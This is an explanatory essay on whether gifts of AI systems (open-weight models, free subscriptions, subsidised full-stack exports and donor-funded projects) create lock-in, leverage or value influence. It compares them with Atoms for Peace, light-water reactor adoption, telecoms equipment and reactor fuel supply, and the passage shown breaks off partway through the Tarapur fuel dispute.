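# Do gifts of AI systems create lasting dependency and spread the giver's values?

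## What is being given, by whom, and what would count as influence

Technology aid is the supply of equipment, software or skills to another country, either free or on easier terms than the market offers. In the 1950s the United States paid for research reactors abroad, and the Soviet Union helped equip Chinese steelworks. Governments, companies and foundations now do something similar with artificial intelligence. They publish models for anyone to download, give away subscriptions, lend money for data centres and pay for AI tools in clinics and schools. Some suppliers say openly that they hope to shape other countries' standards and loyalties this way, and many recipient countries worry that they will succeed.

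Here, a gift is a technology, or access to it, that a state, company or foundation supplies free or below cost, with or without conditions. The supplier is the party that provides it, and the recipient is the country or institution that takes it up. The word implies nothing about motive, and much of the international trade in AI falls outside it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal under which Washington will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, a third of them for Qatar's national AI company and the rest for data centres that American firms run there. This is a sale worth tens of billions of dollars, but it still carries requirements on physical and remote access and on checking customers' identity, and American officials will monitor compliance. Buyers can face as many conditions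 as recipients of gifts do, so it helps to consider a technology's price and terms separately.

### What the recipient holds

A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, that encode what it learned in training. Some developers publish that file. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it and change it, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training that alters a model's behaviour or adds a language or skill. The recipient has a working copy that no supplier can switch off. But the recipient usually lacks the training data and code, and so can adapt the model but not rebuild it. The recipient also has to find chips to run the model on and has no right to the next version.

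Chinese firms lead in this kind of release. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Indian policy institute Takshashila, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times and that other developers have derived over 200,000 models from them. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model the user picks, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024. By 2026 they had roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models, according to Lawfare. Most of the best Chinese models also come with permissive licences, which set few conditions on use, according to the analyst Kevin Xu, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute.

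In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time, where he announced a 29-country body for cooperation on AI and pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries. The Chinese government, which offers this training, and the Chinese companies that publish weights are separate donors. Kotasthane and colleagues see no evidence that the party-state contributed to the breakthrough of DeepSeek, the firm whose January 2025 model made Chinese open weights famous. They think Beijing learned from the warm reception abroad that such releases could improve its standing, and that officials then chose to encourage more of them.

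Free subscriptions and usage credits leave the recipient with much less to keep. They provide hosted access, meaning the model stays on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change it or end the service. OpenAI, for example, made a year of ChatGPT Go, its low-priced paid plan, free to people in India who signed up from November 2025. Those who accepted had an account and a history of past chats. A ministry or university with such accounts is in the same position, except that it may also have built its forms and procedures around them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that American AI companies pursue government agreements and special pricing of this sort without waiting for help from Washington. Hosted access can stop, as it did when Claude models were suspended in June 2026.

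The American AI Exports Program promotes full-stack exports, which are packages of chips, data centres, models, applications and security that a supplier sells or finances together. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14320* (2025), signed on 23 July, directed the Commerce Department to collect such packages from groups of companies and give selected ones priority access to federal support. That support can include direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. The department opened its call for proposals on 1 April 2026 and had received 78 applications by the close, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November it named the first 33 packages, as Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). By then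 the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now prefers "Super Intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and since 30 November companies have been able to apply for backing on single deals without putting together a full stack.

Only part of this will count as a gift. Foreign customers pay for the packages, and the help goes first to American exporters. A package becomes a gift to the extent that public money pushes its price below cost, and public money is limited. IFP estimates that the two agencies most likely to lend have about 305 billion dollars in authorised funding over six years, which has to cover energy, transport and everything else they finance. The biggest American cloud companies expected to invest 650 billion dollars in AI in 2026 alone. In *It’s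 Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to stop the programme from merely endorsing deals that industry would pursue anyway. If the programme ends up doing that, the subsidy will explain little of any influence that follows.

The order left open whether an American company should sell chips to a foreign owner or run a data centre itself and rent out computing power. What the recipient of a full-stack package ends up holding depends on that choice. IFP points out that a company that runs the data centre can check who its customers are and revoke their access, while a direct sale gives up "both visibility and control" once the chips cross the border. It recommends renting to countries that are not close allies, partly for this reason and partly for "stickiness", its term for the steady income and long-term reliance that renting brings.

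American export law now also favours American companies in several large markets. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule due for publication three days after the first 33 packages, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts chips bound for companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud firm can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian one can. Brazil and Indonesia are also on the lists of countries that IFP and the Carnegie Endowment want Washington to court first.

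In a donor-funded project, a foundation or development agency pays, and a local ministry, hospital or school typically runs the result. In May 2026 the Gates Foundation and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the largest deal of this kind between an AI company and a philanthropy, committing 200 million dollars over four years to programmes in global health, life sciences, education and economic mobility. Quartz (2026) reports that the foundation will provide grants and programme design, that Anthropic will provide Claude credits and technical staff time, and that the largest share will go towards health in low- and middle-income countries. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* describes plans that include literacy tools for sub-Saharan Africa and India, and public datasets and benchmarks. The datasets will stay public, but once the credits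 run out, a school that has come to rely on Claude will need a new donor, a budget of its own or another model.

Recipients of donor-funded systems often do not know how well those systems work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that a small number of development and philanthropic funders pay for most of the consequential AI in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and that no major funder requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. They count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems across those regions in a decade. Their organisation, the Eticas Foundation, carries out such audits and would gain from more demand for them. But they list each published case, and even a more generous count would be tiny next to the 234 public-sector algorithms that researchers have documented in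 Latin America alone.

### Why suppliers give and recipients accept

American officials have stated their aims openly. President Trump's order is meant to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. In the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, looked forward to global AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values". The administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, asks agencies to support deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The Carnegie Endowment, which argued for a similar programme, lists its benefits as including soft power, a say when other states draft their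 rules, and a means of denying adversaries access.

Chinese leaders describe their offers as development aid. At a Politburo session in April 2025 Xi called on the country to "help Global South countries enhance their technological capabilities". The heads of the companies that release the models talk mostly about business. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has explained that free models raise demand for computing power, which Alibaba sells; its cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Yang Zhilin, who founded the AI company Moonshot, said in March 2024 that it would very likely be irrational for a firm with the leading model to give it away, and that laggards might do so to stir things up. By August 2025 Moonshot had released a strong open model, and he said that openness helped it find customers who would build on the model. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek gave a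 less commercial reason in 2024, saying that contributing to open source "earns us respect".

Kotasthane and colleagues give five possible reasons for the open releases: Chinese models cost less to train, the releases bring the country prestige, they reduce the income of American rivals, state-directed capital absorbs the expense, and wider use of AI creates demand for Chinese cloud services, hardware and energy equipment. Several can operate at once. Low cost matters most for judging influence, because a cheap enough release can make sense for the firm without any geopolitical purpose.

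Anthropic presents its partnership as a way to "extend the benefits of AI in areas where markets alone will not". The company may also want customers, but the moral argument for sharing those benefits doesn't depend on its motives. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. Their reasons include human rights and the fact that where a person is born is a matter of luck. One of their examples is Volvo, which from 1959 let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

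None of these statements is good evidence that the gifts have an effect, because an official who wants a budget has reason to promise influence and a company has reason to sound generous.

Price matters a great deal to recipients. Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones, the Carnegie Endowment reports, and Chinese state banks usually lend without asking for economic or political reforms, though they may have unspoken expectations about foreign policy. Governments also want data centres in their own countries and models that work in their own languages. Alibaba has advertised support for 119 languages and dialects in its Qwen3 models, against twelve for Meta's Llama 4. Carnegie is unsure whether that reflects better models or bolder marketing, but either way it shows that Alibaba is interested in customers who speak those languages.

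The same governments are wary. IFP sums up their position as wanting "American technology, but not American dependency", and *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) describes a fear in Europe and elsewhere that Washington could use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. The United States tried to ease these concerns at a 2026 summit in India, where it announced that it would include partner countries' leading AI companies in American packages and that volunteers in a new technology corps within the Peace Corps would help put AI into public services. Kotasthane and colleagues recommend that India use cheap models from several suppliers without committing to any of them.

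### Four outcomes under one word

People who say that AI gifts give the giver influence may mean any of four outcomes, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence of another.

| Outcome | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Continued use | The recipient goes on using the technology after the free period or first project ends | Renewals, traffic, systems still running years later |
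| Costly exit | The recipient's switching cost is high: it would pay heavily in money, time and lost function to change supplier or technology | What recipients that left had to spend, and how long it took them |
| Leverage | The supplier can change the recipient's conduct by threatening to withhold supply | A threat, open or implied, and a concession that would not have come without it |
| Value influence | The recipient's norms, rules or opinions move toward the supplier's because of the technology or its terms | Laws, standards or attitudes before and after, set beside those of similar places that did not take the gift |

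Suppose a supplier offers a small country's health ministry a free AI assistant that helps nurses decide which patients to send to hospital.

A ministry may still be using a donated AI system after ten years simply because its nurses like it. If it keeps its records in a standard format and could switch to any of three equally good products in a weekend, the supplier has nothing to threaten it with. If nobody's opinions have shifted either, this is continued use without dependency or any spread of values.

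A health ministry could stop using a donated AI assistant after two years even though leaving is expensive. It would have to retrain 4,000 nurses and rebuild the link to its patient records. The supplier would never have had any leverage if the ministry had been running downloaded weights on its own servers.

A supplier's government can gain leverage before the technology is delivered. Suppose the minister has promised the assistant by spring, with an election due in the summer, and the supplier's government signals that delivery depends on cancelling a telecoms contract with a rival power. The ministry cancels the contract. No nurse has used the assistant yet, so there is nothing to exit from, and the officials who gave way have not changed their views.

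Suppose a health ministry tries a donated AI assistant for a year, decides against it and goes back to its old forms at no cost. Before the trial, nurses told the family about a serious diagnosis first. The assistant coached them to tell the patient directly, as doctors do in the country that built it, and many nurses still do so after the trial ends. The supplier has changed a norm in a country that no longer uses its product and owes it nothing.

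Real cases seldom separate use from dependence completely, but some come close. Carmakers everywhere still fit Volvo's seat belt, and none of them depends on Volvo for it. The OpenRouter figures for Chinese models are likewise evidence only of use. If anything, their steep rise suggests that OpenRouter's customers find it easy to change models and could do so again.

The outcomes contribute to one another. A high switching cost keeps people using a technology that they might otherwise drop. Lock-in occurs when that cost is so high that staying is better than switching, even though another technology would have been as good or better. Dependency is reliance on a supplier for something the recipient cannot soon replace, and it gives the supplier leverage only if the supplier can withhold that thing. A supplier can withhold hosted access but not weights already on the recipient's own servers,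 so the form of the gift matters a great deal to the argument.

### Two earlier programmes, and how AI differs

President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, promising to share American expertise in the peaceful uses of atomic energy. *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s International Assistance Program* is the American nuclear regulator's history of the effort. By 1962, when the most generous funding ended, the United States had made grants for 26 research reactors, given equipment grants to 19 other nations and brought hundreds of foreign students to courses at its national laboratories. Thirty-three nations signed cooperation agreements with the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge. Washington also subsidised the enriched uranium that American-designed reactors used. It did not give away power stations, because the commission's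 chairman, Lewis Strauss, feared that an explosion caused by poorly trained operators would damage American prestige. Officials wanted recipients to see the value of "close association with the United States", and the American nuclear industry wanted to establish a world market while it was still ahead of Canadian and European competitors. In return, recipients accepted safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

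The Soviet Union's aid to China in the 1950s went to heavy industry. After the two states signed an alliance in February 1950, Moscow lent China 300 million dollars at 1 per cent interest, and it later agreed to help build 156 large projects, including steelworks, power stations and a truck factory. China paid for the equipment, largely with exports. The gift was the cheap credit, technical drawings that Soviet institutes handed over for little more than the cost of copying, and know-how transfer, which means teaching people to run, repair and improve a technology. Thousands of Soviet specialists taught in China until Moscow recalled them in the summer of 1960.

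AI differs from a reactor or a steelworks in ways that bear on each of the four outcomes. First, people can copy a downloaded model. A country that received a research reactor had only that one, and it needed a continuing supply of fuel that few others could provide. A country that downloads a model can make as many copies as it has machines to run them and can pass them to its neighbours, so the supplier cannot count the recipients or cut any of them off. Hosted access is more like the reactor's fuel, because the recipient needs the supplier to keep providing it.

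A model also becomes outdated within months, while a research reactor can run for decades. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, puts Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones, a gap that people in the field consider worth paying to close. A single gift therefore loses its value quickly. The supplier has to keep giving, and with each new version the recipient may look elsewhere or the supplier may stop. Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to begin restricting releases around late 2028, once a few firms dominate at home and enough developers abroad have built on Chinese systems. It might delay releases to foreign users or limit access to the strongest models. The forecast rests on a diagram of causes and effects and could easily be wrong about the date, but the mechanism does not depend on the date, because a supplier can withhold the next version even though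 it cannot recall the copies recipients already have.

The last difference is that a model talks to its users. It answers nurses, pupils and civil servants in their own language, including on history and politics. The Carnegie Endowment argues that small design choices in Chinese models, including downloaded ones, could lead people to view China favourably and the United States with hostility, but it reports no measurements of this effect. Atoms for Peace could influence opinion only through the scientists it trained, the agreements it required and the goodwill of governments, so the nuclear record is a much better test of claims about exit and leverage than of the claim that models can shift their users' views.

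## How early adoption makes a technology hard to leave

Many technologies improve as more people use them. Engineers learn from each installation, other firms make parts and software for whatever is popular, and it gets easier to hire people who know the system. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. It gives suppliers a reason to give away early copies, which can improve the product enough to win customers who would otherwise have preferred a rival's.

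In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur begins with an island where everyone starts driving at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to use. At first drivers pick sides haphazardly. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else adopts it, even if it isn't the better side. After that, a small reward for driving on the other side would persuade hardly anyone to switch.

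### A market that five free copies can settle

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Users arrive one at a time as their old equipment wears out. Each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at the time and keeps it for good. Half the users (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Nobody can predict the order in which they will arrive.

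This example uses invented numbers to make Arthur's algebraic payoffs easier to follow. Here, *a* is the number of people who have already adopted A, and *b* is the number who have adopted B.

- An R user gets 10 + 0.5*a* from A and 8 + 0.5*b* from B.
- An S user gets 8 + 0.5*a* from A and 10 + 0.5*b* from B.

An S user therefore gains 0.5(*a* − *b*) − 2 by choosing A over B, which is positive once A leads by more than 4. R users already prefer A, so from then on everyone chooses A, and each choice adds to its lead.

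If nobody gives anything away, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival, until one technology is five ahead. This takes 25 users on average, and each technology has an even chance of winning. If the supplier of A donates five copies before the market opens, the first S user to arrive gets 10.5 from A and 10 from B, and so chooses A, as does everyone afterwards. A smaller gift improves A's odds but doesn't guarantee that it wins. Two donated copies give A a 70 per cent chance of winning, and three give it 80 per cent.

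The cost of going the other way grows with every adoption.

| A's lead over B | What an R user gains by choosing A | What an S user gains by choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 22 | 18 |

At a lead of 40, an S user who chooses B gives up 18, so a government that wanted to rescue B would need a subsidy of more than 18 per user to win S users back. A subsidy of 3 could do so only while A's lead was below 10. Arthur calls an outcome inflexible when a small change in payoffs can no longer affect it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, adds that users' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A supplier may therefore gain simply by persuading buyers that it will win.

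The losing technology can also be the better one. If each adoption of B added 0.8 to its value instead of 0.5, five free copies of A would still capture the first S user, and everyone would still choose A. After a hundred adoptions, the next S user would get 58 from A, but would have gotten 90 from B if those hundred people had chosen B.

Three assumptions in Arthur's model matter for gifts. First, users never choose again, so the model explains why newcomers join the leader but is little help in judging how hard it would be for existing users to leave. Second, the model has no owners who set prices or give copies away, as a donor does. A rival can also respond with its own gift, and if the supplier of B donates five copies too, the lead returns to zero. Third, experience with A does nothing to improve B, which is roughly true of some technologies but not others.

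### Light water in Europe

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) used Arthur's model to explain why most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors. In the 1950s engineers had several workable designs, which differed mainly in the material that slows the neutrons and the fluid that carries away the heat. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both and need enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the uranium atoms that split easily. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, while France and Britain began with graphite and gas. The Canadian and French designs could run on natural uranium, so they needed no enrichment plant.

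Cowan attributes the early lead of light-water reactors largely to the U.S. Navy, which chose them for its submarines and paid for much of their development. By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction. By then Westinghouse and General Electric, the two American firms that made light-water reactors, had finished or begun only eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

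American aid then spread the light-water design abroad. In 1958 the United States signed an agreement with Euratom, the atomic energy community that six western European countries had just founded. It provided aid worth half of Euratom's research and construction budget and supplied enriched uranium at subsidised prices, but its subsidies covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. One early result was Italy's Garigliano power station, which had a General Electric light-water reactor. France had joined Euratom partly to spread its own gas-graphite design across the continent, but in 1969 it gave up that design at home and switched to light water.

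This looks like Arthur's five free copies, but the aid was only part of the reason Europe adopted light water. In 1963 General Electric promised electricity from its Oyster Creek station in New Jersey at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent below the cost that the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965. Cowan describes Americans taking confidence from Europeans abandoning their own designs, and Europeans taking confidence from the rush of American orders. When France switched, eleven years after the Euratom accord, it had these orders to consider as well as the aid. The aid probably brought forward a European move to light water that the navy's head start had already made likely.

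Utilities also relied more on promises than on experience when they bought reactors. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was meant to produce 926. Utilities were betting on how much light-water reactors would improve once they were widely adopted, which fits Arthur's 1989 remark about expectations better than his 1983 model of users who look only at past adoptions.

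It is harder to establish whether Europe ended up with a worse reactor. Cowan regards light water as inferior. He says heavy-water reactors had a better operating record, and Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had looked more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s. But he acknowledges that the operating figures ignore differences in regulation between countries, and that if each country counts as one observation, light water does much better, though still not as well as heavy water, because of very good results in Belgium and Sweden. A 1954 survey of cost studies ranked one kind of light-water reactor cheapest, at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a sodium-graphite design most expensive, at 1.03 cents, but its author thought even this gap might lie within the margin of uncertainty. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit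 if it had become the standard. Nobody can observe that, because the losing designs never got the same funding or operating experience. His evidence shows that light water had not been shown to be better before it won, but this doesn't establish that it was worse.

France's experience also shows that a country can be locked in to a technology without depending on whoever supplied it. The French reactor builder Framatome started with a licence from Westinghouse. France then ordered reactors in long standardised series, built more than fifty of them, and ended the licence in the early 1980s. Framatome went on to sell reactors to South Africa, South Korea and China. France still generates most of its electricity from light-water reactors, and changing would be very expensive, but an American company can't charge it for continuing to use them. France had advantages that few recipients share,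 including a large corps of nuclear engineers from its gas-graphite years and a single state utility to place the orders. Fuel is a separate problem, because a country can master reactor technology and still need someone else's enriched uranium.

### Telephone networks

Telecoms equipment is closer to the infrastructure that AI suppliers now offer. In 2006 Ethiopia's state telephone company accepted about $1.5 billion in credit from ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker, and made ZTE the only supplier for a national expansion. In 2013 Ethiopia split the next expansion, worth about $1.6 billion, between ZTE and its Chinese rival Huawei, although Arthur's model would predict that ZTE would keep the whole network. Mobile networks follow international standards, so a buyer can use different manufacturers in different regions. The new credit also came from China, though, so Ethiopia had added a vendor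 but still relied largely on the same country.

Replacing equipment already in use has been expensive and slow even in the United States. Many small rural carriers there had bought Huawei and ZTE equipment because it was cheap. In 2020 the federal government required carriers that take its subsidies to remove that equipment on security grounds, and it promised to compensate them. The first estimate of the cost was about 1.8 billion dollars. By 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, put allowable costs at 4.98 billion dollars, but Congress had provided only 1.9 billion. It did not authorise the rest until December 2024. In the meantime, many carriers kept running equipment that their government considered dangerous because they could not afford to replace it. A poorer country that wanted to make the same change would have to find the money itself, without a treasury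 as rich as the American one.

Both cases involve equipment bolted to towers, which is expensive to install and lasts a decade or more. How well they apply to AI depends on how much of an AI system is also expensive to install and long-lasting.

### What ties a user to an AI model

Fine-tuning creates the most obvious tie because it changes the weights of one model, and those changes can't be transferred to another. A health ministry that has trained Meta's Llama to read its clinical notes would have to repeat the training to switch to Alibaba's Qwen. It would keep the notes, the test questions and the knowledge of what worked, which are often harder to obtain than the computing time.

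AI Singapore, the city-state's national AI programme, has switched from one developer's models to another's. Its SEA-LION models adapt other developers' models to Southeast Asian languages, and an earlier generation included versions built on Llama and on Google's Gemma. TechNode (2025) reported that in November 2025 the programme moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for its new version. AI Singapore supplied its regional datasets and ran the evaluation, while Alibaba provided technical support and training on a further 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) of Southeast Asian text. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM* (2025) announced that the new model topped AI Singapore's own leaderboard for the region's languages.

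The programme has kept several options open, although the press treated its switch to Alibaba's Qwen as a defection. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, a Swiss model. The programme has stayed with Alibaba for at least one more round, since AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a 2026 model built on the newer Qwen3.6. In Arthur's model, Alibaba's help was a subsidy to the challenger, large enough to win over a user who already had a working alternative. AI Singapore also has public funding and a professional team. A ministry whose one consultant fine-tuned a model three years ago and then left might be unable to make the same change.

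Software tools don't tie users tightly to one AI model. Most programs that run open models can run many different families, and services such as OpenRouter let a customer switch models by editing a line of text. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, cites UBS research on firms that use several models at once, sending simple tasks to cheap ones, some of them Chinese, and saving the expensive ones for complex reasoning and critical code. These firms have already done most of the work of switching. Still, instructions written for one model may work badly on another, and users who switch have to retest every application. For a hospital, the testing could easily cost more than the software.

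It is harder to assess how much staff tie an institution to an AI system. People who talk to a system in ordinary language need little training to switch to another. The ties come from the procedures the institution builds around the system, such as which forms the system fills in, who checks its output and what the auditor has approved, and download statistics don't measure these.

Chips are the part of an AI system most like the telephone tower. A model's weights are numbers that any sufficiently large machine can in principle run, but the speed and cost depend on software tuned to a particular chip. Most open models are tuned for chips from Nvidia, the largest American chip designer, according to Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing AI models. Support for chips from Nvidia's American rival AMD is growing, and Chinese developers increasingly release models with explicit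 support for Chinese chips. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report, says that Nvidia's hardware accounted for 41.6 per cent of the leading models, slightly more than in June. About half of the leading models came with no information on their training hardware, so Nvidia's share of the rest is more than four-fifths.

Chipmakers are working to tie models more closely to their chips. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer report, says that Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, many of them tuned to the company's own chips. It also reports that most American open releases above 100 billion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights) were adaptations of Chinese models. A customer can thus run a Chinese model, adapted by an American company, on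 American chips, and can replace the model much more cheaply than the chips. A full-stack export, which includes chips and buildings, is therefore the form of AI supply most likely to last as long as a telephone network.

### How long a lead has lasted

Open models enjoy increasing returns. When developers publish a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model, known as a derivative, they make the original more useful to the next person. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in March 2026. Its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448, which was 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models, with about 200 more appearing every day. By the end of November the count had passed 170,000. Hugging Face gets more than 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag, and Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it had more than 300,000.

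Downloads show a similar gap. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen in 2026 up to August, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. Alibaba also claims more than 3 billion downloads. Fortune took this as the figure for the previous six months, but CCPIT describes it as the cumulative total across all platforms, which fits the other figures better.

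Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, and a worse one of whether they could stop. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the fullest public study of the subject, counts any request for a model file as a download. An automated testing system can therefore add thousands of downloads, while a ministry that copies a model to its own servers adds one, however many people use it. About three-quarters of the downloads the report tracks are of small models, with under 10 billion parameters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tries to correct for some of this by removing duplicates from Hugging Face's internal records.

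Research papers show more clearly which models people deliberately choose. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at scientific papers that use only one family of models. Qwen accounted for 49.9 per cent of their open-weight choices, and Chinese models as a whole for 60.5 per cent. OpenAI's open-weight models, released in August 2025, appeared in under 1 per cent of those papers.

Two developers lost the lead before Qwen took it, whereas in Arthur's model a lead like Qwen's would now be almost impossible to reverse. According to Lambert and Brand, the French company Mistral's models were the basis for 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023, but European models as a whole had only 4 per cent by February 2026. Meta's Llama overtook Mistral and reached 44 per cent in August 2024, then fell to 11 per cent. Qwen rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026.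 In each period, one region's models accounted for more than half of all downloads and derivatives, as we would expect with increasing returns, but the next leader displaced them within about a year and a half.

Usage on OpenRouter changed even faster. Llama's recorded share of traffic to open models fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, although the data cover only the ten most popular models each month, so some people may still have been using it. A model that the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2 per cent of the traffic by January 2026.

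These leads were so short partly because AI does not fit Arthur's assumption that past adoptions have a permanent effect. A new AI release makes much of the earlier work obsolete, and Hugging Face finds that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) likewise describes a gap between open and closed models that "resets every release cycle".

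Experience with one technology also benefits its rivals. The tools and tests that developers build around one AI model mostly work with the next, and so does much of what they learn. If, in the worked example, each adoption of A adds 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, and the reverse holds for B, an S user switches to A only once A's lead passes 8, so five free copies would not settle the market. If the whole benefit reaches both technologies, no lead is large enough to make S users switch while they still prefer B. AI models seem to fall between these two cases.

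Lambert expects Qwen's lead to be harder to undo than its predecessors'. In *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from his newsletter Interconnects, he describes an advantage that "will take year(s) to unwind". Alibaba publishes models in nearly every size, so a developer who outgrows one can move to another in the same family. Neither Mistral nor Meta kept that up for as long. Llama and Gemma each kept about 10 per cent of new derivatives during a year in which Meta and Google released few models, which suggests that some users don't switch. But six months after its release, OpenAI's larger open model had about twenty times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its size had at the same age, so a newcomer with a good product can still find users quickly. Western releases gained ground again in autumn 2026.

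Lock-in to particular models is therefore still weak, at least among the developers who account for nearly all of these downloads. They change models as part of their job and can switch most easily. Governments that run a donated assistant in hundreds of clinics, or have bought a data centre full of one company's chips, probably face costs closer to those of the rural telephone carriers. Developers could also become more locked in. Many left Llama after a disappointing release in April 2025, but Qwen has not yet had one. If most Qwen users stayed through a year of weak releases, that would be much better evidence of lock-in than another billion downloads.

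## When reactor fuel can be cut off

A utility that buys a light-water reactor needs new fuel every year or two for as long as the plant runs. The supplier can threaten to stop delivering that fuel, even though it cannot take back the finished plant. Governments have had this leverage over other countries' reactors since the 1960s. They have seldom gained much from it, and some of their customers have switched to other suppliers because they feared a cutoff.

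### Why the fuel is hard to replace

In the enriched uranium that fuels a light-water reactor, 3 to 5 per cent of the atoms are the easily split kind, against 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. Enrichment plants raise the share by passing uranium gas through many stages. The same technology can make material for a bomb, so a country that wants its own plant must accept close inspection or face sanctions, and few have tried. Siddi and Silvan (2024), in *Nuclear energy and international relations*, report that Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, has 43 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and Urenco, a British, Dutch and German firm, has 32 per cent. One French and one Chinese company have about 12 per cent each.

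The enriched uranium then goes into a fuel assembly, a bundle of metal rods that fits only certain reactors. Russian-designed pressurised-water reactors, known as VVERs, take hexagonal bundles, while most Western ones take square bundles. A rival manufacturer has to design its own version, test it inside a working reactor for several years and convince the national regulator that it is safe.

Contracts add to the dependency. In early 1975, GAO, which audits federal agencies for the U.S. Congress, reported that customers for American reactor fuel had to sign eight years before the first delivery and commit for at least ten years, sometimes thirty.

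Other features of the trade help the customer. Utilities usually keep enough fuel for at least a year, so a missed delivery gives them time to look for another supplier. Fuel can travel by ship, lorry or plane, whereas a gas pipeline follows a fixed route. Siddi and Silvan add that the world's enrichment plants can produce about a fifth more than reactors need.

### India refuses

Tarapur, on the coast north of Mumbai, has two small light-water reactors that General Electric built in the 1960s with the help of a cheap loan from the American government. In a 1963 agreement meant to last 30 years, the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium the plant needed, and India agreed not to buy it from anyone else.

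India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. Congress eventually responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, which denied American fuel to countries like India unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. Inspectors could already visit Tarapur, but Washington now wanted them to visit the plants and laboratories India had built for itself, including any that could make material for bombs.

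Deliveries were already late. A 7.6-tonne shipment of fuel, due in September 1977, still needed an export licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Carter told India's parliament in January 1978 that the fuel would come. But American environmental groups asked for new hearings, and in March the NRC postponed its decision because two members were absent.

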